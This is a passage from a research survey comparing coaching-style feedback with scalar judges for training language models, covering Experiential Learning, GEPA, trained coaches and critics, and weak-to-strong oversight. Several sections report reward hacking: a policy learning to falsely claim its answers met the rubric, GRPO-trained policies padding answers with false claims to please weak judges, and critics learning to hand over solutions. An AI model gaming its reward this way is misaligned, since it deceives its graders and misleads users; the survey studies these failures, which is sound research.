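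Ye and colleagues did not use a judge that strong. Their feedback models were GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and much smaller models: the two main policies themselves and, in the test of different teacher prompts, Qwen3-4B. A stronger model would presumably write better advice as well as give better scores, so the coach might keep its lead. Their data on this are mixed. Switching to GPT-4o for feedback shrank the lead on four of five benchmarks for Qwen3-8B but left it about the same for OLMo-3-7B.

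Combining text and scores worked better than either alone. Zheng and colleagues added a rubric teacher to GRPO, mainly for above-average answers and for low-scoring answers that had tied. They removed the teacher once the policy stopped getting closer to it. On medical questions, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 64.4, compared with 58.4 for GRPO and 56.1 for the teacher alone. Wang and colleagues distilled first and then used GRPO, which did best in every combination of model and benchmark they tested. A teacher gives quick, detailed guidance, but the policy can learn only so much from it. A reward lets the policy keep improving after that. Ye and colleagues compared coaching with judging but did not try them together.

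### Whether coaching reduces reward hacking

Ye and colleagues also claim that coaching reduces reward hacking, based on a comparison between training prompts and new ones. They trained Qwen3-8B with itself as the feedback model, then tested it on 1,000 of its training prompts. The judged policy had improved more than the coached one on these prompts, but less on AlpacaEval, WildBench and new WildChat prompts (where it gained 1.1 points and the coached policy gained 1.9). The results were similar with GPT-4o as the feedback model.

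The coached policy clearly generalised better. Reward hacking could explain this, but the judged policy may also have become too specialised in prompts it had seen three times. If GPT-4o graded responses to the training prompts, as it did for the benchmarks, then the judged policy's larger gain on those prompts held up under a model other than its own judge. That suggests overfitting to the prompts more than exploiting quirks in Qwen3-8B's grading.

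A more direct test compares the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's, as Liu and colleagues did with their gold standard. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second judge from another model family and measures only how much the gap between the two judges' scores grows, so a training judge that is too generous by a constant amount doesn't affect the result. Ye and colleagues don't report this measure.

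In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a similar test on policies trained with GRPO. They had three frontier models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Much of the hacking therefore came from weak judges, and using a stronger judge is an alternative to coaching for reducing it.

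Another finding by Mahmoud and colleagues gives some support to distillation. They measured how close a policy's probabilities were to those of the same policy with the rubric in its prompt. This closeness tracked the frontier models' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), even when the training judge's scores kept rising after real progress had stopped. Distillation from a rubric teacher trains the policy towards much the same thing, though the measure might become less reliable once training targets it.

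The best evidence that distillation avoids some bad habits comes from Rezaei and colleagues. They had a model extract and check the factual claims in medical answers by Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Claims per answer | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| Rubric teacher | 25.8 | 35.1% |
| GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as judge | 38.4 | 45.1% |

That works out to roughly 5, 9 and 17 false claims per answer. GRPO had taught the policy to write more, which helps it score well on a rubric that mostly rewards including things. The rubric teacher reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A rubric that doesn't penalise false statements will mislead a teacher too, and a coach that relies on it may also overlook them. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with a strong judge, frontier models preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric and the untrained one when they didn't.

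Training on scores doesn't always lead to reward hacking. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one policy on a teacher's finished answers and then trained it with GRPO. It learned to claim that its answers met the rubric, for example that one was at least 7,000 words long. A keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of its answers to technical questions, and its average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 when the judge was told to ignore them. Another policy started with on-policy distillation and then had the same GRPO training with the same judge. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and its score hardly changed when the judge was told to ignore the claims. Both policies learned from scalar rewards, so the difference came from their starting points.

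Ye and colleagues limit their claim to hacking caused by compressing an assessment into one number. They accept that a biased feedback model is a separate problem that coaching doesn't solve.

### Grading, checkpoints and ties

GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, graded every benchmark and, in half of the comparisons, served as the judge or coach. Both methods used the same rubrics and the same grader, so a general bias would raise both scores. That bias could still favour coaching, because advice can convey the wording and preferences in GPT-4o's rubrics more directly than a rating can. Ye and colleagues checked their main conclusions with a stronger proprietary model and saw consistent trends, but give no figures. AlpacaEval, WildBench and Arena-Hard provide some protection against the effect Mahmoud and colleagues found, because on these benchmarks GPT-4o compared answers with another model's instead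 of grading them with the training rubrics.

The scores are also averages over the three best checkpoints, the saved versions of the policy. Training took about 88 steps (three passes through 7,500 prompts in batches of 256), and the researchers saved the policy every ten steps, so they chose the best three of eight or nine checkpoints. They describe no separate validation set for this choice. Robert and Qader give an example from an influential self-distillation experiment, in which the best checkpoint scored 43.9% on a maths competition and the policy at the end of training scored 41.1%. Choosing checkpoints this way raises the results of both methods, but it helps a method more if its scores fluctuate more. It also hides any decline late in training, which would be relevant to the claim about reward hacking. The leads of four or five points on AlpacaEval and WildBench are probably too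 large for these problems to explain, but the leads below one point, on WildChat or in the test of different teacher prompts, may not be.

Ye and colleagues don't report answer length. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, the best Qwen2.5 policies trained with GRPO wrote answers 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as those from policies trained with a rubric teacher, without consistently better scores. If the same happened in Ye and colleagues' experiments and GPT-4o favours long answers, the results understate the coach's lead. But a coach that keeps recommending more detail or a closing offer to adapt the text could also make answers longer, and then the bias would favour the coach.

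The comparison also depends on how coarse the judge's scores were. Ye and colleagues attribute much of the judge's disadvantage to ties among good answers, but they don't say how often all eight answers to a prompt received the same rating. Zheng and colleagues report that 10.9% of the groups of eight answers in their experiment tied before training, and only a third of those tied at a score above zero. Their reward was a weighted sum over the criteria, which can take many more values than a rating from 1 to 10, so ties may have been more common with Ye and colleagues' judge. Using a judge's expected score, the probability-weighted average described earlier, would also break most ties without any advice.

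Finer scores don't necessarily make better rewards. Gunjal and colleagues compared a single rating based on the whole rubric at once with a weighted sum of separate verdicts on each criterion, and the single rating gave better results overall. They note that fixed weights are hard to tune. GRPO also tends to magnify small differences between scores, which could hurt training further if those differences are mostly noise. Ye and colleagues' baseline is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't test their explanation. A run with expected scores would show whether the coach's lead comes from the content of its advice or only from giving the model something to learn from when ratings tie.

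## Coaching a model whose weights do not change

Experiential Learning uses a coach's advice to update a policy's weights, but the advice can also stay in the prompt. Keeping it there suits developers who use a model through a company's interface and have no access to its weights. Some methods use the advice to rewrite the model's standing instructions, while others train a separate coach to give better advice.

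### Rewriting the prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, improves a system's prompts by rewriting them. The system may call a language model several times, for example to write a search query and then to answer a question. GEPA starts from short seed prompts and a set of training tasks, some of which it reserves for validation.

In each round, GEPA picks one of its existing prompts and runs the system on a few training tasks. A feedback function returns a score for each attempt and, where possible, text such as a compiler's error message or a list of unmet criteria. A language model uses the attempts and feedback to identify what went wrong and write a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA keeps it and tests it on every validation task. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation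 score.

In one system, the seed prompt only instructed the model to write a search query from a question and a summary of the first search. GEPA's final prompt instructed it to use the second search to find what the first had missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

An optimizer that always revises the best prompt tends to get stuck on one strategy. GEPA instead keeps prompts that have the top score on at least one validation task, drops any that another prompt dominates, and picks among the rest in proportion to how many tasks each one leads. If two prompts remain, one leading on six tasks and the other on two, GEPA revises the second a quarter of the time, even if its average score is lower. Across four benchmarks, this selection method improved on the seed prompts by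 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Seed prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several searches) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims by searching) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
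| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better on five of the six benchmarks with about a sixth as many attempts on average. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. GEPA used most of its attempts to validate prompts rather than to produce feedback.

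The two search benchmarks account for more than 90% of GEPA's total lead. Their seed prompts barely described the job, so better instructions could add a lot. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA, which suggests it may not have trained for long enough. It also updated only a small set of added weights, though Agrawal and colleagues got a similar result when they trained all of the model's weights.

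In a later paper, *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) gave reinforcement learning much more training. GEPA's lead author was one of the main contributors. On CodeIO, a test of predicting what a program will output, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2%, while reinforcement learning reached 41.4% after 1,100 steps, or about 280,000 attempts. On a hard version of HoVer, GEPA raised accuracy from 2.6% to 10.1%, and reinforcement learning reached 19.7%. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that better prompts alone usually can't match weight updates. GEPA's original win is therefore best read as a result about what works with relatively few attempts.

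Alternating between optimising the prompt and training the weights did better than either alone, with 43.7% on CodeIO and 22.9% on HoVer. But optimising the prompt once and then training the weights did no better than reinforcement learning alone. The prompt apparently has to keep changing as the model changes.

GEPA also needs a minimum budget. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), GEPA returned the seed prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs with 250 calls, and in 5% of runs with 1,000 calls.

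### Prompts that fit the training tasks too closely

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri et al., 2026) tested GEPA on two newer reasoning models. On 250 problems from MATH-500, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from finishing with a complete answer that the grading program could read, so its maths may not have improved much.

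Neither model improved on HotpotQA, where GEPA had earlier shown its largest gain over GRPO. The task differed from the earlier one because Giummarra and colleagues supplied ten paragraphs with each question, so the model did not have to search. With Qwen, GEPA returned the seed prompt. With DeepSeek, the new prompt scored 1.3 points higher in validation but 0.8 lower on the test, a difference small enough to be chance.

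Giummarra and colleagues explain why a small validation gain means little. If an optimiser tries $k$ prompts on $n$ tasks and keeps the best, then even if none of them is really better than the seed, the apparent gain will be roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{2 \ln k},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference in score between the new prompt and the seed on a single task. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with nine prompts, 100 tasks and $\sigma = 0.181$, this comes to 3.8 points, well above the observed 1.3. On MATH-500, chance would explain about 3.4 points. The observed gain was 6.0, and it carried over to the test.

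Reflecting on a few failures can also produce a prompt that is too specific. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA learned from 30 maths problems, and its prompts scored 34.0% on new problems, compared with 62.4% for the seed prompt. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), an agent's prompt grew from 5 lines to 195 and included separate lessons for individual training tasks. The longer prompt made the agent worse on other tasks.

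### Training the coach

The model that writes GEPA's reflections never gets better at writing them. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (Chen, Ye et al., 2026) trains the coach and freezes the actor, the model that does the task. The coach starts as a copy of the actor.

The actor first answers a problem $x$. The coach reads the problem and the full answer, and writes advice $e$. The actor then tries a problem $z$ with the advice in its prompt, and a program checks the new answer $y'_z$. The reward for the advice is

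$$r(z, e) = V(z, y'_z),$$

where $V$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Chen and colleagues tried two versions. In the same-instance version, the actor retries the original problem. In the cross-instance version, it tries a set $P$ of other problems, and the reward is its average success:

$$r_{\text{same}} = r(x, e), \qquad r_{\text{cross}} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{z \in P} r(z, e).$$

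In the catering example, a note that the factor is 12.5 would earn only the same-instance reward, while advice to divide the number of guests by the recipe's yield could earn both.

The coach learns through GRPO. It writes eight pieces of advice about the same first answer, the actor makes one new attempt with each, and advice that led to success becomes more likely. The actor receives up to 8,192 tokens of advice, but the coach's training signal is a scalar reward from a verifier, so good advice gets no reward if the actor makes a careless mistake.

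The table gives the actor's accuracy under the same-instance reward. In self-refinement, the actor rereads its whole first attempt without a coach. The last two columns come from longer runs, in which the coach revised its notes after every attempt:

| Task and actor | First attempt | Self-refinement | Untrained coach | Trained coach | Untrained coach, tenth attempt | Trained coach, tenth attempt |
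|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.4 | 36.5 | 23.4 | 65.4 | 28.4 | 73.0 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 3.8 | 10.6 | 7.6 | 23.6 | – | – |
| Maths, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 66.1 | 67.8 | 69.9 | 71.0 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 67.7 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 82.6 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 85.6 |

On the two games, the untrained coach was less useful than simply rereading the first attempt, in line with the weak results from untrained critics in earlier tests. Training more than doubled the actor's success with a coach. The researchers had left some of the rules out of the games' instructions, so the first attempt revealed things that the actor had no other way of knowing. (In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target.)

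On maths with Qwen3-8B, an untrained coach added 6.1 points, and training the coach added only one more point. The gap between the trained and untrained coaches grew to 2.7 points by the tenth attempt. Ten attempts with an untrained coach produced about the same score as two with a trained one.

### More advice or more room to think

Chen and colleagues also compared coaching with raising the actor's limit of 16,384 tokens per maths attempt. Doubling the limit without a coach raised Qwen3-1.7B from 61.4% to 67.9%, the same score it reached after one round with a trained coach. Qwen3-4B rose to 77.0% with the doubled limit, compared with 78.6% with the coach. Much of the coach's benefit on maths may therefore come from letting the actor continue work that it lacked the tokens to finish.

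Ten attempts scored 71.0% and 82.6%, better than the doubled limit. Chen and colleagues conclude that coaching makes better use of extra computation, but the two conditions did not use equal amounts. Ten attempts and nine rounds of advice can take up to about 238,000 tokens, seven times the doubled limit. Actual use was probably lower, since attempts became shorter as the notes improved. A majority vote over ten independent answers would be a fairer comparison.

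### Teaching or passing on a solution

Under the same-instance reward, a coach does best by solving the problem and telling the actor what to write. For example, one of the published notes for FrozenLake lists the position of each hole on a three-by-three board and the winning moves, down twice and then right twice. The actor only has to copy those moves, so a success rate of 65.4% doesn't show that it learned to play.

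The cross-instance test removes this shortcut because each map is different. In both games, coaches trained with the cross-instance reward raised the actor's success on new maps far above its level without advice, and by more than coaches trained with the same-instance reward did. Some of their advice must therefore have been general, such as the rules of the game. But the advice was not always sound. One published note describes the rules and then recommends a fixed route as the best strategy, but that route leads into a hole on the map in the other note.

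On maths, the same test gave very different results:

| Advice in the actor's prompt | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 71.0 | 77.2 |
| About another problem, from the untrained coach | 49.9 | 62.5 | 78.0 |
| About another problem, from the trained coach | 51.3 | 63.7 | 78.4 |

Advice about one maths problem made the smaller actors much worse at others and barely helped the largest. Chen and colleagues suggest that separate maths problems share little hidden structure. The coach's useful advice on maths was therefore specific to the problem, but it could have ranged from a hint about a faulty step to the final answer. In the same-instance version, the coach's instructions include recording candidate answers. Deleting those answers from the notes before the second attempt would help to separate the effect of hints from that of solutions.

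Some evidence suggests that coaches learn a skill that extends beyond their training tasks. Coaches trained only on maths problems gave slightly better advice on FrozenLake and Sokoban than an untrained coach, raising success by 2.9 and 1.8 points respectively.

### Advice in the middle of a task

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, reduce the coach's incentive to pass on solutions by choosing tasks in which it can't see everything it needs. Their agent answers questions that require several searches or does household chores in the text game ALFWorld. The coach can't write out the whole solution before the searches return results.

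During training, the researchers stop a frozen Qwen3-4B agent at a random step. A critic, which starts as the same model, writes 16 critiques of the work so far, each with an analysis and advice for the next steps. The agent continues from that point once with each critique, and the critique is rewarded if the agent completes the task. Averaging the reward over five continuations per critique gave similar results to using one. After training, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task.

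The table gives the agent's success rates. MuSiQue is the set of search questions, and the agent searched either 20 supplied passages or Wikipedia:

| Critic | MuSiQue, passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.56% | 10.38% | 23.79% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 23.25% | 16.06% | 20.24% |
| Kimi K3, untrained | 29.13% | 19.19% | 30.22% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 46.88% | 21.13% | 49.72% |

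Training the critic helped far more than replacing it with Kimi K3, a much larger model, except on Wikipedia, where the difference was within the margin of error.

Polezhaev and colleagues also trained the agent itself on the supplied passages with a version of GRPO. Without a critic, it reached a success rate of 49.69%, slightly higher than the untrained agent with a trained critic. They then froze the agent and trained a new critic for it, which raised the success rate to 63.56%. As with GEPA, combining advice with weight updates worked better than either alone.

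The critic trained on Wikipedia questions also helped the original agent with kinds of tasks the critic had not trained on. Success rose from 26.95% to 34.38% on harder web searches and from 44.69% to 48.75% on customer service for a shop. These tests had only 64 and 40 tasks, respectively, but they suggest some of the advice was general. For example, the critic often advised making another specific search, which suited an agent that tended to stop too early.

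The critic was instructed not to complete the task, but it sometimes came close. In one example, the agent had already found the paper it was looking for, and the critic told it to return that title as the final answer. This was useful advice about when to stop, but it also included the answer.

When Polezhaev and colleagues tried the same training on maths, after a few hundred steps the critic increasingly wrote out solutions for the agent to follow. The reward favours this because general advice that gives the agent a 70% chance of success would earn 0.7 on average, while a correct solution that the agent always copies earns 1, the maximum. If the critic can solve the problem, it therefore can't earn more by teaching.

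### What the reward changes in a critic

*Learning to Coach* had a precursor in programming, *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trained a critic for a frozen code generator. The critic started as a copy of the generator, a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 32 billion parameters. In the first stage of the method, called CTRL, the model writes critiques with test results in its prompt, and the critic learns to imitate them without seeing those results. GRPO then trains the critic with a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

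Each critique ends with a verdict on whether the program is correct, so Xie and colleagues could measure the critic as both a judge and a coach. They used difficult problems from CodeContests. The verdict score below is an average F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms:

| Critic | Verdict score | Solved after one revision | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
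| None | – | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained | 61.19 | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After imitation | 68.55 | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.10 | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

Training the critic by imitation made it a much better judge, but its critiques led to no more solved problems than before. Reinforcement learning made its critiques much more useful while hardly improving its verdicts. This is unusually clear evidence that judging and coaching are separate skills, even within one model.

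Nearly two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the generator breaking fewer correct programs. The last two columns are shares of all programs, and only 7.88% of programs were correct at the start. So the critic trained only by imitation led the generator to break 38% of its correct programs, compared with 11% for the final critic.

This matters more when revision continues for several rounds. If a share $p$ of the programs is correct, a revision keeps correct programs correct with probability $a$ and fixes wrong ones with probability $b$, the next share is

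$$p_{\text{next}} = a\,p + b\,(1 - p).$$

If these probabilities never changed, the share would settle at $b / (1 - a + b)$. This limit is 75% for the strong critic that Xie and colleagues simulated ($a = 0.9$, $b = 0.3$) and 33% for their weak critic ($a = 0.7$, $b = 0.15$). Real gains slow down sooner because the remaining problems are harder. After five rounds, critiques from CTRL's critic had raised the share of solved problems to 16.24%, compared with 12.48% for critiques from GPT-4o and 9.21% for those from the untrained critic.

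The gains were much smaller on easier benchmarks. Five rounds raised the LiveCodeBench score from 30.54% to 33.39% and the score on a set of basic programming tasks from 77.83% to 78.68%.

### When no program can check the revision

A critic for summaries or conversation can't get its reward from tests. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, use a judge instead. Their method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), has the actor revise its first answer $y_0$ five times with the same critique $c$. A Qwen2.5 judge with 72 billion parameters compares each revision with $y_0$. The critique's utility is the average result:

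$$\text{CU}(c) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{PS}(y_j, y_0),$$

where $M$ is the number of revisions and PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the first answer. The judge sees each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. If it prefers the revision in seven of the ten comparisons and the first answer in three, the utility is 0.7.

RCO then trains the critic towards the distribution

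$$p^*(c) \propto p(c)\, e^{\text{CU}(c)/\beta},$$

where $p(c)$ is the original critic's probability of writing the critique and $\beta$ limits how far training can move it. With $\beta = 0.5$, for example, a critique with a utility of 0.9 would become $e^{(0.9 - 0.4)/0.5}$, or about 2.7, times as likely relative to one with a utility of 0.4.

Yu and colleagues compared this with a more obvious method, in which the same judge reads two critiques and says which is better. GPT-4 then measured the utility of each trained critic's advice on new prompts in five areas, including conversation, maths and code:

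| Critic | Before training | Judge compares critiques | Judge compares revisions (RCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J 13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM 13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

The judge was a much better guide when it assessed what the advice led to than when it assessed the advice itself. Kim and colleagues later got a similar result for creative writing.

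RCO's critic can still learn the judge's biases. If the judge favours long answers, advice to add detail will have high utility whether or not the detail is useful. GPT-4 may also favour long answers, which would inflate the scores in the table. But RCO's critics also led to more accurate revisions than the other critics on benchmarks with known answers, including coding benchmarks where programs had to pass tests, so at least part of their advantage was real.

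## Weak critics for stronger models

The critics in the last section learned from a program or judge model that checked whether their advice had worked. Such checks are harder to get when the policy is more capable than its supervisor. A person or a weaker model may not be able to judge whether a long proof is sound, and training on their verdicts would then reward answers that only look right. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight.

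### Learning from a weaker model's labels

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a strong pretrained model on a weaker model's answers, mistakes included, to test whether the student could outperform its teacher. It did, and they called this effect weak-to-strong generalization. A GPT-4-level model fine-tuned only on a GPT-2-level model's answers recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct labels, a student that scores 70% has recovered half of the gap.

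This is surprising because training pushes the student to reproduce the weak labels, including the wrong ones. In most explanations, the student has some advantage over its teacher, such as greater capacity, or training that stops before the student learns the teacher's errors.

Another approach is to remove the weak model's labeling errors before training the strong model. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak model's internal activations to predict which of its labels are correct, and trains the strong model only on those. Other methods, such as the one described in *Allspark* (2026), don't use weak labels. That method compares a weak model before and after reinforcement learning, and rewards the strong model for writing text that this training made the weak model more likely to produce.

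### Why advice may be easier than a verdict

On-Policy Critique Distillation (OPCD), a method from 2026, uses the weak model only as a critic. The critic only has to suggest a direction for revision that isn't misleading, not solve the task or decide which answer is right. The strong model supplies the knowledge to carry out the revision.

In the catering example, a weak model that can't reliably divide 150 by 12 would be a poor source of labels and a poor judge of whether 12 is the right factor. But it could still advise checking that the scaled recipe makes 150 portions, and a stronger model that followed this advice would find the mistake.

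Some evidence suggests that a critic can be useful without being a good judge. *Critique-RL* found that critics rewarded only for the revisions they led to became more helpful but remained poor at telling good answers from bad ones. The CTRL critic's advice also improved far more than its verdicts during reinforcement learning.

However, judging an answer is sometimes easier for a model than critiquing it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared two ways of using a model to choose the better of two answers. One used the model's estimate of whether each answer had a flaw, and the other used its written critiques, after a person or a program had checked them. The estimates led to better choices for summaries and logic puzzles, and the critiques for addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap showed no sign of closing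 in larger models, which could apparently detect flaws that they didn't put into words.

The argument also depends on how often the strong model is already right, since revisions can break correct answers. When half of its answers are correct, revision helps if it is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to break a correct one. When 90% are correct, revision has to be more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a correct one. The same critic can therefore become harmful as the strong model improves, unless the model also gets better at ignoring bad advice.

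### A small model advising a larger one

The small judges in JETTS mostly failed to help larger generators, but OPCD reports better results with newer models. Before any training, Phi-4-mini critiqued answers by Phi-4-14B, a much larger model from the same family. Phi-4-14B answered each question up to 16 times and revised each answer in response to its critique.

They also tested how much the quality of the critique mattered, by choosing one critique per question and reusing it for all the answers. The "best" critique had turned a wrong answer into a correct one, where such a critique existed, and the "worst" had done the reverse. The tests were IFEval and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. "Any of 16" counts a question as solved if at least one of 16 final answers is correct:

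| Condition | IFEval, one try | IFEval, any of 16 | GPQA Diamond, one try | GPQA Diamond, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 61.61 | 77.82 | 50.51 | 83.84 |
| A separate critique for each answer | 72.11 | 90.76 | 51.99 | 90.40 |
| Best critique, reused | 73.81 | 90.94 | 51.52 | 92.42 |
| Random critique, reused | 71.29 | 88.54 | 51.99 | 87.37 |
| Worst critique, reused | 68.29 | 87.99 | 51.52 | 83.33 |

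The gain on IFEval is large, but much of it may not come from the content of the critiques. Over 16 tries, even the worst critiques produced 10.2 of the 12.9 points. Rereading the instructions and trying again may be enough for Phi-4-14B to fix a missed word limit, but none of these conditions had it revise without a critique.

The first-try scores for the reused critiques are also hard to interpret. In the published procedure, the critique is chosen from as many attempts as the budget allows. With one attempt there is only one critique to choose, so the best, random and worst conditions should be identical. But their IFEval scores differ by up to 5.5 points, so either the selection drew on more attempts or chance has a large effect.

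On GPQA Diamond, the first-try gain of 1.5 points is about three of the 198 questions. The gain over 16 tries is larger, but this measure can be misleading for multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among four options would give at least one right answer in 16 tries 99% of the time ($1 - 0.75^{16}$). Critiques could therefore raise the score just by making the final answers more varied.

Two other experiments include the missing control. In the creative-writing test by Kim and colleagues, the trained critic's advice added 2.78 points, far more than revising without a critique. A generic request for improvement added 1.01 points, and a critique of a different answer added 0.55. Most of the gain therefore depended on advice about the answer being revised, though the critic was the same size as the writer.

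Yu and colleagues tested critics with 7 to 13 billion parameters on answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Compared with the revisions the large model made without a critique, revisions were better with critics trained on the outcomes of revision and worse with critics trained on a judge's preferences between critiques. A small critic can therefore help a much larger model, but a critic trained the wrong way can make revisions worse even when its advice is plausible.

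### Counting the extra answers

Each critique also costs an extra answer from the strong model, because the model has to write a revision. Sixteen revised answers require 32 answers in total, plus 16 critiques. This table instead compares conditions in which the strong model wrote the same number of answers. It includes a third test, in which Qwen3-1.7B advised Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from the AIME:

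| Answers written by the strong model | IFEval, alone | IFEval, with critiques | GPQA Diamond, alone | GPQA Diamond, with critiques | AIME, alone | AIME, with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.99 | 72.11 | 62.12 | 51.99 | 81.67 | 75.00 |
| 4 | 72.33 | 79.71 | 74.75 | 66.67 | 81.67 | 81.67 |
| 8 | 75.53 | 84.64 | 81.31 | 77.27 | 83.33 | 81.67 |
| 16 | 77.82 | 88.05 | 83.84 | 86.36 | 86.67 | 85.00 |

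Critiques keep a clear advantage on IFEval. On GPQA Diamond they help only at the largest budget, and on the AIME they never do better than independent answers. When the number of attempts was equal, the first-try AIME score rose from 71.67 to 75.00, a gain of two problems.

This comparison is biased against critiques, however, because it counts every independent answer but only the revised half of the answers in the critique method. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of final answers and the same amount of computation. Saunders and colleagues ran such a test on summaries and found that writing several revisions without a critique and choosing the best one appeared to work better than using critiques.

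*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) found the opposite for agents. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, eight new attempts guided by a critic improved the reward by 7.54 points late in training, compared with 0.23 for eight new attempts without a critic. But that critic trained alongside the agent, so this is better evidence for critiques in general than for weak critics.

### Training on critiques that pass two filters

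OPCD also uses the weak model's critiques to update the strong model's weights. The strong model writes eight answers to each prompt, the weak model critiques each one, and the strong model writes a revision. Two checks then decide whether to keep the critique:

$$\text{keep} = r_{\text{outcome}} \times r_{\text{rubric}}.$$

The outcome check is 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The rubric check is 1 if the critique is relevant to the original answer and useful for revising it. The rubric check is needed because a strong model may reach the correct answer even after reading a vague or irrelevant critique.

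The rest works much like SDPO. The teacher is a copy of the strong model that is given the critique. After each pass through the data, the strong model writes new answers and the weak model critiques them.

A critique can pass the outcome check even when the first answer was already correct. Phi-4-14B initially follows about 62% of IFEval's prompts correctly, so a critique that changed nothing would pass about 62% of the time on similar prompts. Only the rubric check could filter out such a critique.

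OPCD's developers trained Phi-4-14B with critiques from a fine-tuned Phi-4-mini, and Qwen3-4B with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B. The second pair learned from 129 GPQA questions outside the Diamond set, and the test used another 121. The strong models had no critiques during testing:

| Test | Before training | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average accuracy | 61.60 | 68.74 | 68.69 |
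| IFEval, any of 8 | 75.97 | 80.41 | 78.19 |
| GPQA, average accuracy | 38.22 | 42.67 | 39.26 |
| GPQA, any of 8 | 70.25 | 76.86 | 76.86 |

On IFEval, the improvement lasted until the end of training and was about two thirds as large as the first-try gain from critiques in the prompt. On GPQA, average accuracy fluctuated between checkpoints and finished only a point higher than it started. The best average and the best score over eight tries came from different checkpoints.

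### When the supervisor doesn't know the answer

The outcome check is a serious problem for the oversight argument because it compares the revised answer with the correct one, which a real weak supervisor may not know. The supervisor would then have to judge whether the revised answer is correct, and OPCD was meant to avoid relying on such verdicts.

If the correct answers are available, the strong model can also learn from them directly. The table compares each policy only with itself before training, so it doesn't show whether training with critiques works better than training on correct answers or on the weak model's labels.

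Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on revisions by its own base model, which is weaker because it has had less training. Before writing each revision, the base model was given the correct answer and told whether the original answer was right. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.55% on the eight benchmarks, compared with 63.75% for GRPO, which rewards correct answers. The weaker model's text therefore helped a little more than rewards alone, but the supervision still depended on the correct answers. Qwen3-8B had also done better with its own critiques.

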